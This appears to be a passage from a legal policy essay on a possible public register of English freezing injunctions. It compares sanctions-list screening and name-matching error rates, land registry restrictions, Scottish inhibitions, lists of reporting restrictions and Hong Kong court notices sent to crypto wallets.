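Since 1 January 2026 a two-year pilot has also put more of the parties' own documents online. It covers the Commercial Court, the London Circuit Commercial Court and the Financial List (Judiciary of England and Wales, *New pilot to provide greater access to Commercial Court case documents*, 2025). Under the Ministry of Justice practice direction for the pilot, parties must file public copies of their written arguments within two clear days of the start of the hearing. They must file public copies of witness statements, affidavits and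 expert reports within 14 days of the day each document is used or referred to in court. Anyone can then obtain copies through CE-File.

The pilot covers only public hearings. If the judge in the £5 million case sat in private on Monday, the affidavit from that hearing stays out of public view, at least until someone relies on it in open court. If the return date is public, the applicant's allegations could be online two weeks later. Documents attached to affidavits, which would probably include any bank statements, are exempt. The pilot also does not change the rules on copies of court orders. An agent monitoring CE-File might therefore find a detailed accusation of fraud against the respondent without finding the order setting out what the respondent may spend.

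Parties can ask the judge to withhold or redact a document, and so can an outsider named in it. According to the pilot's guidance, people sometimes find out late that someone has criticised them in evidence. Older material is less complete, and the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Open Justice and the Missing Dimension* (2026) warns that chance may determine whether a court still has copies of documents central to a case.

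### Open justice and the respondent's reputation

Once the respondent has the order, the main remaining arguments for secrecy are commercial confidence and harm to someone against whom nobody has proved anything. Commercial confidence has some weight. *Release of court documents to people who are not parties*, from ICLR, the publisher of the official law reports, quotes a list of good reasons to refuse access that includes privacy, trade secrets and commercial confidentiality. A respondent's sworn list of its assets would interest competitors. But a register could leave out that list, and any account numbers in the order, and show only the respondent's name, the case number, the sum and whether the order is still in force.

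Even so short an entry could lead a lender to refuse to renew a loan or a supplier to demand cash in advance. Yet the judge who made the order has usually not decided whether the respondent owes anything. Blake Morgan describes *Rogachev v Goryainov* (2019), in which the court discharged a worldwide freezing order at the return hearing because the applicant had not been frank enough when it first applied. An order can cause trouble even when few people know of it. Haider's barrister told the court that a payment of legal costs was late because the freezing order had led to compliance queries at a bank.

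Open justice allows the public to hear allegations before they are proved. Anyone can attend a public fraud trial before the judge has decided whether the allegations are true, and the claim form may have been available for a year by then. The 2011 guidance recognises no general exception for privacy or confidentiality, and the parties cannot agree to one between themselves, because the public has its own rights to open justice. A respondent who feared only embarrassment would probably be refused a private hearing.

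Whether the state should publish an index of respondents remains an open question. A judgment includes the respondent's answer to the allegations, and perhaps the judge's doubts about the applicant, but screening software would extract only a name and a large sum from the index. Commercial database providers would copy the entry within hours and might keep it long after the court had discharged the order. The case law on open justice mostly concerns who may attend a hearing or read a document, so it gives limited help with a machine-searchable list.

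### When a register could publish

The case against publication is strongest before the applicant has served the respondent, because an entry could then defeat the order. A register could withhold the entry until the applicant confirmed service. If the applicant could not find the respondent, the entry could appear at 4.30 pm on the return date, the time that the model order already uses for the judiciary's website. A judge could extend the delay if the strict-necessity test were met. After that, the objections concern reputation and privacy. Short entries, prompt removal when an order ends, and perhaps limits on who may search could at least partly address them.

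Because of the delay, the agent at the third firm would search on Wednesday afternoon, find nothing and send the £400,000. By Thursday the respondent would already know about the order and might try a firm that the applicant had never heard of. A public entry could then stop the payment without giving away the order. For the first few days, only a private channel could warn firms without alerting the respondent, much as the European Union's account preservation order reaches the bank before the debtor learns of it. Searches would need some protection too, since a respondent who discovered that a bank had just looked up its name might guess that there was an order.

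## Sanctions lists and bank-style screening

Banks already check their customers against official sanctions lists, so these lists are the obvious model for a register of freezing injunctions. Sanctions are restrictions that a government imposes for reasons of foreign policy or security, and an asset freeze is the kind closest to a freezing injunction. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the American lists. In Britain, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) publishes the list, and HM Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) enforces the asset freezes.

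### How a person gets on a list

In the US, the president usually creates a sanctions programme by executive order, and OFAC then lists people who meet its criteria. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), some criteria concern conduct, such as drug trafficking, and others concern status, such as holding a post in a certain government or being a close relative of a listed person. OFAC can also list people for giving material support to someone already listed.

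A British minister can list a person on "reasonable grounds to suspect" that they have been involved in an activity specified in sanctions regulations, or that they act for or have links with someone who has. When the minister cannot yet meet that test, the *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018* (2018) allows an urgent listing that follows a similar one by the US, the European Union, Australia or Canada, if this is in the public interest. An urgent listing lapses after 56 days unless the minister certifies that the ordinary test is now met, or extends the listing once for another 56 days.

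Neither government has to prove wrongdoing in court before listing someone, just as an applicant doesn't have to prove its claim to get a freezing injunction. But the British government publishes its reasons for a listing, while a judge's reasons for granting a freezing injunction may never be published.

### What an entry contains and how software gets it

Until 28 January 2026, Britain had two overlapping sanctions lists. The government then stopped updating OFSI's Consolidated List, leaving the UK Sanctions List as its only list of designations (FCDO, *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations, 28 January 2026*). Firms whose software still used the old list had to switch.

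The FCDO's *Format guide for the UK Sanctions List* describes the fields in each entry. A person's name takes up to six fields, and aliases, spelling variations and the name in its original script are recorded separately. An entry may also give a date of birth, nationality, passport and national identity numbers, addresses and official position. A company's entry can include its registration number, parent and subsidiaries. One field lists the sanctions that apply, because some people face a travel ban but no asset freeze. Every entry has a Unique ID, though someone listed under several regimes may have more than one.

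The British format has no dedicated field for a cryptocurrency address. OFAC records the address after a label such as "Digital Currency Address - XBT" (XBT means bitcoin). According to OFAC, its search tool finds a crypto address only if the user enters it exactly. Exact matching makes sense for wallet addresses because one wrong character makes a different address, whereas a name with one different letter may well belong to the same person.

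Anyone can download the complete lists. The British list comes in seven formats, including XML and CSV, which software can read easily. The web address of each file stays the same when the FCDO updates it. OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists* offers its principal list, the SDN List, in three versions of XML as well as CSV, fixed-width text and PDF. OFAC's *Sanctions List Service* also archives files that contain only the changes. Both governments send email alerts, and OFAC publishes hash values, short codes that let a bank check that nobody has altered its copy of a file.

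A bank has to update its copy of a sanctions list often. In July 2026 alone, OFAC added 178 people and organisations to the SDN List and removed 133, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026). US Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* describes one batch of 84 removals, which included people about whom OFAC had too little information for effective screening. OFAC also improved the identifying details in 22 entries and resolved 18 sets of duplicates. A register of freezing injunctions would also be hard to screen against if courts recorded only the respondent's name.

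### How screening works

Screening software first puts names into a common form (normalisation), typically by removing accents and punctuation, ignoring capitalisation and endings such as "Ltd", and converting other scripts into the Latin alphabet. Word order can also cause misses. According to the guide to the UK government's *UK Sanctions List search tool*, an exact-phrase search may fail because the name field puts the surname first.

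The software then measures how similar two names are. If the user turns on fuzzy matching, the British tool allows words of five or more characters to differ by up to two characters, so a search for Alexander also finds Aleksander. Words of three or four characters may differ by one, and shorter words get no fuzzy matching. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* instead gives each name a score of up to 100, using the Soundex algorithm to compare sounds and the Jaro-Winkler algorithm to compare characters. An upgrade in January 2021 kept both and added a third, according to OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search*.

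The standard Jaro-Winkler formula shows why fuzzy matching produces mistakes. Let *a* and *b* be the lengths of the two names, *m* the number of characters that match in roughly the same position, and *t* half the number of matching characters that are out of order. The first step is:

J = ⅓ × (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m)

The second step adds a bonus for the number of identical letters at the start, *p*, up to a maximum of four:

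Score = J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J)

Alexander and Aleksander have eight matching characters and the same first three letters, so J is about 0.896 and the score is about 0.93, or 93 out of 100. Alexander and Alexandra also have eight matching characters but share more letters at the start, and they score 96. On this measure alone, a bank that sets its threshold low enough to catch Aleksander will also flag Alexandra. OFAC does not recommend a threshold, so each firm has to choose one.

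Comparing other details can reduce these mistakes. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm*, the documentation for a commonly used matching tool, describes methods that score the names first, then lower the score if the country or date of birth differs.

A score above the threshold produces an alert, which normally goes to a member of staff. Human intervention is "critical" at this point, according to OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?*, because software flags people who are not targets. OFAC's *FAQ 5*, which it updated in September 2026, sets out the review:

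1. Check which list produced the alert. Screening products often mix sanctions lists with others, such as the FBI's most wanted list.
2. Compare the whole entry with what the bank knows about the customer, and ask for more documents if necessary. If only the surname matches and the birth date is different, the bank may be able to dismiss the alert and make the payment.
3. If several details match and nothing rules the customer out, check whether an exemption or a licence covers the payment.
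4. If neither does, freeze the money or reject the payment, as the particular sanctions require, and report this to OFAC within 10 business days.

OFAC will not confirm whether a match is correct. An AI agent with access to the customer's file could do much of the comparison in the second step, but the bank would still be liable if the agent got it wrong.

Screening can also miss people who are on the list. In February 2023 Bank of Scotland processed 24 payments, totalling over £77,000, through the account of a man under UK sanctions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *UK's OFSI Imposes £160,000 Penalty on Bank of Scotland*. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) explains that the bank's software had missed a spelling variation of his name.

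Screening that matches names correctly can still fail if it happens at the wrong time. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's review *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) describes a bank that screened a payment before sending it. The payment came back shortly after the sender had come under sanctions. The bank did not screen it again, and returned the money to the sender when it should have frozen it. Software that checked a register of freezing injunctions when a customer gave an instruction, but not when the money left, could similarly miss an injunction registered in between.

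### Sanctions and freezing injunctions compared

Since 15 June 2022, OFSI has been able to impose a civil penalty on a firm for breaching sanctions without showing that the firm knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was in breach. Lawyers call this strict liability, and OFAC can impose civil penalties on the same basis. OFSI's *Monetary Penalty and Enforcement Guidance* (2023) traces the UK change to an Act that Parliament passed in March 2022.

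In May 2026 OFSI penalised Deutsche Bank over two payments totalling £635,618.75 to Okko, a Russian streaming platform that a company under UK sanctions had recently acquired. Trade Treasury Payments' *UK sanctions watchdog fines Deutsche Bank after Russia-linked payments slip through screening* reports that the bank's software checked Okko's name, but its data supplier had no information about the new owner. OFSI found no evidence that the bank knew or suspected anything, according to Firth and O'Connor's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026). They infer that OFSI might have tolerated the first payment, made on the day the owner was listed, if the bank had not made the second a month later.

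If a freezing injunction had covered Okko and nobody had told Deutsche Bank, the payments would not have put the bank in contempt. Sanctions law also offers no safe harbour to firms that search. The guide to the British search tool says that relying on its results does not limit anyone's liability.

Strict liability gives firms a powerful reason to screen, although US law has generally not required them to. That is changing for companies that issue stablecoins, which are crypto tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the GENIUS Act of 2025 is the first federal law to require any US business to maintain a sanctions compliance programme. Under rules the US Treasury proposed in April 2026, issuers could be strictly liable even for trades between other parties. Sullivan & Cromwell doubts that an issuer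 could always identify a sanctioned trader whose wallet address is not on OFAC's list.

| | Sanctions with an asset freeze | English freezing injunction |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A minister or government agency | A judge, at the request of a private party |
| Who is bound | Everyone within the state's jurisdiction | The respondent, and third parties who know of the order |
| Is ignorance an excuse? | Not from a civil penalty, though it may reduce one | Yes, for a third party accused of contempt |
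| Publicity | The government publishes the name | There is no general list, and the order is often secret at first |
| How much it freezes | All the listed person's property | Usually assets up to a stated sum |
| Duration | Until the government removes the name, or an urgent UK listing lapses | Until the order expires or the court ends it, or the respondent provides the agreed security |
| Permitted payments | Those that an exemption or government licence covers | Those that the order allows, or that the applicant's lawyers agree to in writing |

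A licence is official permission to do something that sanctions would otherwise forbid. Anyone who meets the conditions of a general licence can use it, and governments publish these licences, so software can read them. A specific licence covers only the people and transactions it names, and a bank may need to see a copy. The applicant's written consent under a freezing injunction is more like a specific licence, except that two law firms can agree it by email without asking any official.

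Like freezing injunctions, sanctions reach property that a search by name would miss. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company's assets are frozen if listed people together own at least half of it, even if the company is not on the list. Two listed people with 25% each would meet the threshold. British sanctions cover companies that a listed person owns or controls.

The two systems differ most in the effect of publication. A sanctions listing binds everyone in the jurisdiction at once, and it is published so that thousands of firms will stop dealing with the person. People still try to get their money out, and the FCA has seen transfers leave accounts shortly after the owner was sanctioned. But a British bank that makes such a transfer is in breach whether or not it has read the list.

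A freezing injunction binds a third party only once that party knows of it, so publishing the order too early could defeat it by tipping off the respondent before third parties are bound. A register whose entries bound everyone at once would avoid this, but every firm would have to search it before every payment.

### False alerts and the people they affect

There are few reliable public figures on how many screening alerts are false. OFAC says only that "many" potential matches are false. The FCA found that firms commonly count their true and false matches for senior managers. But firms rarely publish the results.

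The FCA reports that, among the firms that screened, 95% had found no true match among their clients since 2022, and 98% had found none among the payments they screened. Any alerts the 95% received about their clients were therefore false, unless staff had wrongly dismissed a real match, as some firms in the FCA's review had done. Both figures are percentages of firms, so they do not give the share of alerts that were false.

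The best-known case about false matches is *TransUnion v Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold businesses a service that compared a consumer's first and last names, but not date of birth, with OFAC's list. In February 2011 a car dealer in California ran a credit check on Sergio Ramirez, and TransUnion reported that his name matched one on the list. The dealer refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name.

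Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whom TransUnion had flagged as possible matches. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then had to decide which of them had suffered a "concrete" harm, because a federal court can award damages only to people who have.

By five votes to four, the court held that only 1,853 of them had suffered such a harm from TransUnion's failure to take reasonable care over its matches. TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses during the seven months the case covered. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared their injury to defamation. The other 6,332 had misleading alerts in their files, but TransUnion had not sent those alerts to any business in that period. Kavanaugh compared this to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. For everyone except Ramirez,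 the court also rejected two claims about the letters TransUnion had sent to consumers.

Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought that TransUnion had violated the legal rights of all 8,185 and that this was enough for them to sue. He pointed out that the company had lost an earlier case about the same service and had still not started to compare birth dates.

The decision concerns who can sue in US federal courts and would not settle a claim in England, but the majority's distinction is useful for anyone designing a register. A bank that privately flags the wrong Alexander and clears him ten minutes later does him little harm, but the damage is much harder to undo if the bank's AI agent tells another firm that he may be subject to a freezing injunction.

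### A hypothetical register and ten million customers

In an invented example, a bank screens its 10 million customers against a register of freezing injunctions, and 1,000 of the customers are respondents. The software correctly flags 95% of the respondents (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other customers (its false-positive rate).

- Correct alerts: 95% of 1,000 = 950
- False alerts: 0.1% of 9,999,000 = 9,999
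- Share of alerts that are correct: 950 ÷ (950 + 9,999) = about 9%

Because there are 9,999 other customers for every respondent, even a false-positive rate of one in a thousand produces about ten false alerts per respondent. If each alert took ten minutes to review, the 10,949 alerts would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The share of alerts that are correct also depends heavily on how rare respondents are. With only 100 among the same 10 million customers, it would be below 1%.

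Now suppose the software matches a unique identifier, such as a tax or company registration number, and wrongly flags only one customer in a million. If its sensitivity is still 95%, it misses 50 respondents as before, but it produces 950 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so about 99% of its alerts are correct.

Matching by identifier works only if both the order and the bank's records contain it. Brazil's courts can send banks a tax number, but an English freezing injunction usually identifies an individual without one. Company respondents would be easier to match, since every company registered in the UK has its own number. For individuals, even a date of birth would remove most false alerts.

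The right threshold may also differ from the one a bank uses for sanctions. A missed sanctions match can lead to a penalty, so banks have reason to tolerate many false alerts. If Parliament provided that an entry in the register did not by itself give anyone notice, missing a freezing injunction would not put the bank in contempt, though the applicant could lose a great deal. The bank could then reasonably investigate only matches where the name and at least one other detail agreed.

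### Applying the order after a correct match

Once a bank confirms a sanctions match, it freezes everything the person has there unless it finds an exemption or licence. It cannot treat a freezing injunction the same way, because the order allows the respondent to make some payments. Blocking all payments could stop a business from paying wages that the order permits.

Suppose the agent at the third firm now has an authentic copy of the £5 million order and has identified its customer as the respondent. To decide whether to send the £400,000, it would need the terms of the order in machine-readable form and some facts that are not in the order.

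| Field | Possible entry for the £5 million order | What the agent would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sum | £5 million | The value of the respondent's other assets, less any mortgages on them |
| Territorial reach | England and Wales | Where those other assets are |
| Assets covered | Everything the respondent owns or controls, including assets in other names | Which other people's accounts the respondent controls |
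| Living expenses, for an individual | £1,500 a week | What the respondent has already spent this week from other accounts |
| Legal costs | A reasonable sum | Whether the payment is for legal work, and how much work there was |
| Business payments | Those in the ordinary and proper course of business | What the payment is for and what is normal for this business |
| Consents | None when the judge made the order | Anything the lawyers have agreed since |
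| Status | In force until the return date | Any change the court has made since |

The order permits the payment if the respondent would still have £5 million at the agent's own firm afterwards, in England and free of any security. The agent can then approve it without knowing about the respondent's other assets. But if the respondent has only £900,000 there, the payment would leave £500,000. Unless an exception applies, it would then be lawful only if the respondent has at least £4.5 million elsewhere in England and Wales, and the agent cannot find that out from its own records.

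This shortcut does not work for a proprietary injunction, where the agent would need to know whether the £400,000 came from the disputed fund. A register would therefore also need a field for the type of order.

The applicant's lawyers may have the respondent's sworn list of assets, but even they could not be sure whether the order permits a payment, because the list may be out of date within months. They could agree to the payment in writing, and the agent would then not need to value any assets. A reliable, current record of these consents could be more useful to software than a detailed summary of the original order.

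## Public records of court restraints on land, publication and crypto wallets

Some public records show that a court has restrained someone. A buyer can find a freezing injunction recorded against a house in England, and a lender can search for a debtor by name in Scotland. The Law Commission has designed a public list of orders that delay press reports of criminal trials, and claimants in Hong Kong have sent notices of injunctions to crypto wallets. A searcher has to start from a property, a name, a case or a wallet address, which largely determines what an AI agent that handles payments could find.

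### Freezing injunctions on the English land register

HM Land Registry records who owns land in England and Wales, title by title. An applicant who has obtained a freezing injunction can ask for a restriction on the respondent's title, which stops the Registry from registering a sale, mortgage or other dealing except on stated conditions. Under *Standard forms of restriction* (2024), part of the Land Registration Rules, an applicant can also rely on an undertaking that the respondent gave in place of a freezing order, as Haider did in July 2023. Someone who has only applied for a freezing order can also ask for a restriction.

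HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 19* sets out the standard wording. The main version, Form AA, gives the name of the court, the date of the order and the case reference. It also gives the name and address of a person, normally the applicant. No dealing by the owner can be registered without that person's consent or a further court order. Form BB does the same where the frozen asset is a mortgage that the respondent holds over someone else's property.

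Form AA has no space for the maximum sum or the exceptions, so it can block transactions that the injunction allows. Suppose the respondent in the £5 million case has £8 million of assets in England, free of any mortgage. The injunction would allow the respondent to give a £400,000 flat to a relative, because £7.6 million would remain. The Registry would still refuse to register the gift unless the applicant consented or the court made a further order.

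Buyers have good reason to check the land register, because someone dealing with a registered owner can assume that the owner's powers are unlimited, apart from limits that appear on the register or that the Land Registration Act 2002 imposes. A buyer who searches and finds no such limit therefore already has much of the protection that a safe harbour would give a bank. But a buyer who had heard of a freezing injunction elsewhere and knowingly helped the respondent break it could still be in contempt.

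A restriction controls what goes on the register but does not stop the owner from signing a contract. It has no effect on a lender whose mortgage was already on the register. It also does not stop the Registry from entering a notice, which protects the priority of another person's claim to the land. The restriction gives the applicant no priority. If the applicant had no reasonable cause to ask for it, anyone who suffers loss as a result can sue.

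The Registry normally writes to an owner who has not agreed to a restriction and allows 15 working days for an objection. It skips this step if the restriction reflects a court order. The applicant in the £5 million case could therefore send a certified copy of the order on Monday, and the Registry would not have to warn the respondent first. The exemption does not seem to cover Form CC, which is for an application that no judge has decided yet. An applicant who used Form CC before a secret hearing would probably tip off the respondent.

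Once the restriction is on the register, the respondent can see it as easily as anyone else. Because money in a bank account can be moved in seconds and a house takes weeks to sell, an applicant may prefer to notify the banks before applying to the Registry. Waiting is riskier when a sale is about to complete. A buyer's lawyer can make an official search that protects the purchase from later entries for a limited period. The court can override this protection by ordering the Registry to enter the restriction immediately, but the registrar must then normally tell whoever made the search, so the buyer's side may learn of the injunction within days.

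A restriction can stay on the register after the injunction has ended. The applicant cannot withdraw one that reflects a court order, even with everyone's consent. Anyone can apply to cancel it, without a fee, by providing evidence that it is no longer necessary. It can also be removed by court order, and the Registry may cancel an entry that is clearly superfluous. A Form AA restriction is therefore good evidence that a judge made an order on a certain date, but weaker evidence that the order is still in force.

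The agent at the third firm probably knows its customer's home address, and could look up the title before sending the £400,000. The words "freezing order" are in the title of Form AA but not in the text that goes on the register, so the agent would have to recognise the standard wording. It would then have the case reference and know whom to ask for a copy of the injunction. The agent might even get the applicant's certified copy from the Registry, where most documents are open to the public, unless the Registry had agreed to keep sensitive information private. The restriction affects only the house, but the injunction behind it would usually cover bank accounts too, so a firm that had seen the entry could no longer say it suspected nothing.

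This works only if the respondent owns registered land and the applicant has found it. *Practice guide 19* also warns that a restriction will be hard to justify if the claim relates to someone other than the registered owner. A flat registered to the respondent's company might therefore have no restriction on the register, even if the injunction covered it.

A software agent preparing the paperwork could also check the wording of a company's written consent and the signatory's details. The consent must give the signatory's full name and position, and it must agree to the registration of the sale, not just to the sale. A conveyancer can receive the consent by email, and the Registry relies on the conveyancer having no reason to doubt that it is authentic. A professional would still be answerable for whether the email was real.

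### Scotland's Register of Inhibitions

An inhibition is a Scottish restraint that prevents a debtor from voluntarily selling land or buildings or borrowing against them. A creditor can use one after winning in court or while the case is still going on. Scottish lawyers call the second kind inhibition "on the dependence". Unlike a restriction in England, an inhibition goes on a register that people search by name.

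Registers of Scotland's *Register of Inhibitions* describes a search usually used by solicitors, conveyancers and banks. A firm with a business account pays £1 to search up to six names, and a member of the public pays £30 plus VAT. The public search lists full and partial matches from a five-year period, and a copy of any listed document costs £25 plus VAT. At the business rate, the bank in the earlier example would pay about £1.7 million to search all 10 million customers once, and would learn only about restraints on Scottish land.

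The creditor's representatives submit the documents and pay £25 to register each one. According to the staff manual of Registers of Scotland, the public agency that keeps the register, the short entry for a notice of inhibition identifies the creditor and debtor and gives a date. The prescribed form asks for the debtor's name and address but not a date of birth. The full document for an inhibition also shows whether it covers all the debtor's land or only a particular property. Partial name matches would flag the wrong people, as they do in sanctions screening, although the address would help to rule them out.

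Unlike Form AA, an inhibition does not stop a sale from being registered. Registers of Scotland's *Insolvency* explains that a deed by an inhibited debtor takes effect when it is registered, but the creditor can later ask a court to set it aside. A buyer who did not search for inhibitions could therefore pay for a house and then lose it. Under section 157 of the *Titles to Land Consolidation (Scotland) Act 1868*, an inhibition does not cover land that the debtor acquires after the creditor has registered the inhibition or an earlier notice of it.

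Unusually, the public may be able to find out about an inhibition before the debtor does. To register an inhibition, the creditor needs a certificate that an officer has served it on the debtor, who could sell the property between service and registration. To guard against this, the creditor can first register a notice of inhibition, which warns that an inhibition may follow. Under section 155 of the *Titles to Land Consolidation (Scotland) Act 1868*, the inhibition then takes effect from the start of the day of service if the creditor registers it within 21 days, counting the day the notice was registered as the first.

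| Date | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The creditor registers a notice | Buyers and lenders can find the warning, but the debtor is still free to sell |
| 8 June | An officer serves the inhibition on the debtor | None yet, because the creditor has not registered it |
| 15 June | The creditor registers the inhibition | It takes effect from the start of 8 June |

If the creditor waited until 22 June to register, the inhibition would take effect only from that day. The same would be true if there had been no notice.

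A debtor who checked the register on 2 June could try to sell before 8 June, and on the wording of section 155 the inhibition would not affect a sale completed by then. But finding a buyer and completing the sale in six days would be hard, and the buyer's solicitor would probably see the warning. An early public notice is therefore more tolerable for land than for bank accounts.

The creditor can discharge an inhibition, either completely or for one property. If the parties have settled and the creditor refuses to discharge it, the debtor can ask the court to recall it at the creditor's expense. As with Form AA, the entry may remain after the dispute ends unless someone takes one of these steps.

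In England, the government publishes at least one list of people under civil court orders, the *List of general civil restraint orders*. It names people whom judges have barred from starting court claims without permission, usually after a series of meritless ones. Each entry gives the person's surname and forenames, the court and the date when the order ends, but no date of birth or address. Software can use the end date to ignore an expired entry that nobody has removed. It could not always do this with a register of freezing injunctions, because many of those orders continue until the court says otherwise.

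### The proposed list of reporting restrictions

Journalists have a problem similar to that of banks. Under section 4(2) of the Contempt of Court Act 1981, a judge can order the press to postpone reports of a criminal case that might prejudice a trial. The order can bind a newspaper that had nobody in court. In 2014, England and Wales had no formal system for telling the press about these orders, and it was unclear whether a publisher had to know of an order to be in contempt or whether recklessness was enough.

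The Law Commission's *Contempt of Court (2)* (2014) proposed a two-tier online list of orders restricting publication. Anyone could see the name of the case and when the order would end. Subscribers could also read the terms of the order, and everyone else could telephone the court. If a judge had restricted the naming of the parties, the public list would show a case number and an anonymous title. Scotland already had a similar list and also sent the full terms to selected media organisations.

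The terms needed more protection because they could contain the fact that the judge wanted to keep from the jury. An order might forbid newspapers to mention a defendant's previous conviction for violence, and a juror who read the order would learn of the conviction. Subscriptions would cover the cost of the second tier. They would also identify its users, since a bank transfer or card payment could link each user to a postal address if someone leaked an order.

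To find out how much work the public list would take, the Law Commission ran a two-month pilot from 24 June 2013 in seven of the 84 Crown Court centres. It deliberately included the Old Bailey and Southwark, which it expected to make the most orders, and selected the other five at random. The courts made 19 orders:

- Old Bailey: 11
- Bolton: 3
- Bournemouth: 2
- Portsmouth: 2
- Southwark: 1
- Salisbury and Woolwich: none

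Entering each order in a spreadsheet took one to two minutes. Court staff spent between no extra time and half an hour preparing the information, and some of those who took longer said the form was new to them. From these results, the Commission estimated that there would be at most about 120 orders a month nationally, or three to four hours' work for whoever kept the list.

The Commission thought 120 was probably far too high, because the Old Bailey had made more orders than the other six courts together. A fairer estimate would count the Old Bailey and Southwark separately and apply the average of the other five courts to the remaining 82. Those five made seven orders in two months, or 0.7 per court per month, which gives about 57 a month for the 82. Adding six a month for the Old Bailey and Southwark gives a national total of about 63. Five courts is a small sample, but either figure would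 be manageable.

The pilot did not test removing expired orders. Many section 4(2) orders end when a trial ends, so someone would have to keep checking whether the trial was over. The Commission believed that this would be cheap if the administrator had access to the courts' electronic records. It would be harder for freezing injunctions, since court records would not show changes that the parties had agreed in writing. One or two minutes is therefore a reasonable guess at the time needed to add a freezing injunction to a register, but it gives little indication of how much work it would take to keep the register accurate.

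Some respondents to the consultation worried about delays. The Crown Prosecution Service feared that a journalist might check the website before an order appeared, find nothing and publish. The Commission replied that there were few orders and updating was quick. It was less concerned about entries that stayed too long, since nobody can be in contempt of an expired order. At worst, a newspaper would delay a story unnecessarily. A bank relying on an outdated entry, however, could refuse to pay a company's wages.

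The Law Commission also considered how the list would affect a publisher accused of contempt. If the law required actual knowledge of the order, a court could often infer it from the order's presence on a well-known list. Electronic records might also prove that the publisher had opened the page. If recklessness was enough, a publisher would probably lose if the order was on the list. A publisher who checked the list and found nothing would be safe in most circumstances.

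This gives some support to the fear that a register of freezing injunctions would create a duty to search, because the list would have made ignorance harder to plead even with no change to the law of contempt. But the criminal courts' practice directions already made reporters responsible for asking about an order if they were in doubt, whereas banks have no such general responsibility for freezing injunctions. A statute that set up a register of freezing injunctions would still need to state what an entry proved and whether it gave anyone notice.

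There is little sign that the government has built the list. The last step recorded on the page for the Law Commission's 2014 project, *Contempt of court*, is that ministers welcomed the recommendations and would consider a database as they replaced old technology. The courts service was already planning a computer system that would make reporting restrictions available automatically. Since October 2025, criminal procedure rules have instead made applicants responsible for notifying the media directly, using email lists kept by the courts. A newspaper on the relevant email list is notified, much as a bank is notified of a freezing injunction when the applicant chooses to serve it.

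The Law Commission has since returned to contempt without making the list a priority. The Transparency Project's *An end to secrecy in family courts* reports that in October 2024 the Commission regarded reporting restrictions as outside the scope of its new review. Part 1 of the resulting report, published in November 2025, deals with liability and the role of the Attorney General, according to the summary in the Law Commission's *Contempt of Court* (2025). The Law Commission's *New framework to modernise contempt of court laws* explains that one proposal would treat criminal proceedings as active from charge instead of arrest. This would help publishers work out when the general rules on prejudicial reporting apply, but not whether a judge had made a particular order.

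The Commission scheduled part 2 for 2026. The Law Gazette expected it to cover reporting, procedure, sanctions and appeals. The Society of Editors (2025) listed part 2's subjects as powers, procedure, sanctions, costs and appeals, but did not mention reporting restrictions.

### Court notices in crypto wallets

A crypto wallet has a public address, and anyone can look up its transactions on the blockchain, the shared ledger that records them. If an exchange holds the wallet for a customer, an applicant can serve the exchange. No firm holds a non-custodial wallet, and the person who controls it may be anonymous. Claimants in Hong Kong have therefore sent court notices to the wallets themselves.

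In December 2024, the Hong Kong court in *Worldwide A-Plus Investment Ltd v A-Plus Meta Technology Ltd* allowed legal notices to be sent as tokens to two wallets on the Tron blockchain. The victim of an online scam had lost about 2.65 million USDT, a dollar stablecoin. According to Cointelegraph's *Hong Kong court serves tokenized legal notice to illicit Tron wallets*, the suspects had moved much of the money before the tokens arrived, and eventually sent it to exchanges.

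A larger case, HCA 533/2025, followed in 2025. Someone had exploited a weakness in a crypto company's smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, and taken about $50 million in the stablecoin USDC. The money went to one non-custodial wallet and soon afterwards to another. *World's First?* (2025), by the claimant's law firm Howse Williams, describes three ways the court allowed the firm to contact the wallet holders: a message attached to a blockchain transaction, a message through a service called BlockScan Chat, and a non-fungible token (NFT), which is a unique digital item. An English judge had already allowed a related method in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* in 2022.

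A notice of this kind typically reaches a wallet as follows:

1. The claimant's lawyers put the court documents on a web page.
2. They or a technology company create a token that carries a link to the page.
3. They send the token to the wallet's address. The holder usually does not have to accept it, because anyone can send a token to a public address.
4. The blockchain records the transfer. Anyone who looks up the address on a block explorer, a website that displays these records, may then find the token and follow the link.

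The blockchain proves that the token reached the address and when, but not that anyone opened the link. If the linked web page disappears, the token may be useless. Some wallet apps hide tokens from unknown senders because fraudsters also send tokens with links, and a careful person or AI agent might ignore a genuine court notice for the same reason. Nothing about the token itself shows that it came from a court, so a forger could send one.

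Howse Williams argues that the notices "taint" the wallets, because people can trace later transactions and see the injunction. But when the holder sends USDC to a new address, the NFT carrying the notice normally stays in the original wallet. A shop paid from the new address would have to trace the money back to that wallet to find the notice. Even a firm paid directly from the original wallet may see only the sender's address and the amount. Its software does not need to list the wallet's other contents unless someone has set it to do so.

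### Whether a token removes ignorance as a defence

Yip, Li and Wong, of the law firm Han Kun, write that anyone intending to deal with a wallet would see the injunction on the blockchain and could not plead ignorance. Joshua Chu, a consultant at the company that supplied the tokens in the first case, told Cointelegraph that completing a transaction would violate criminal law.

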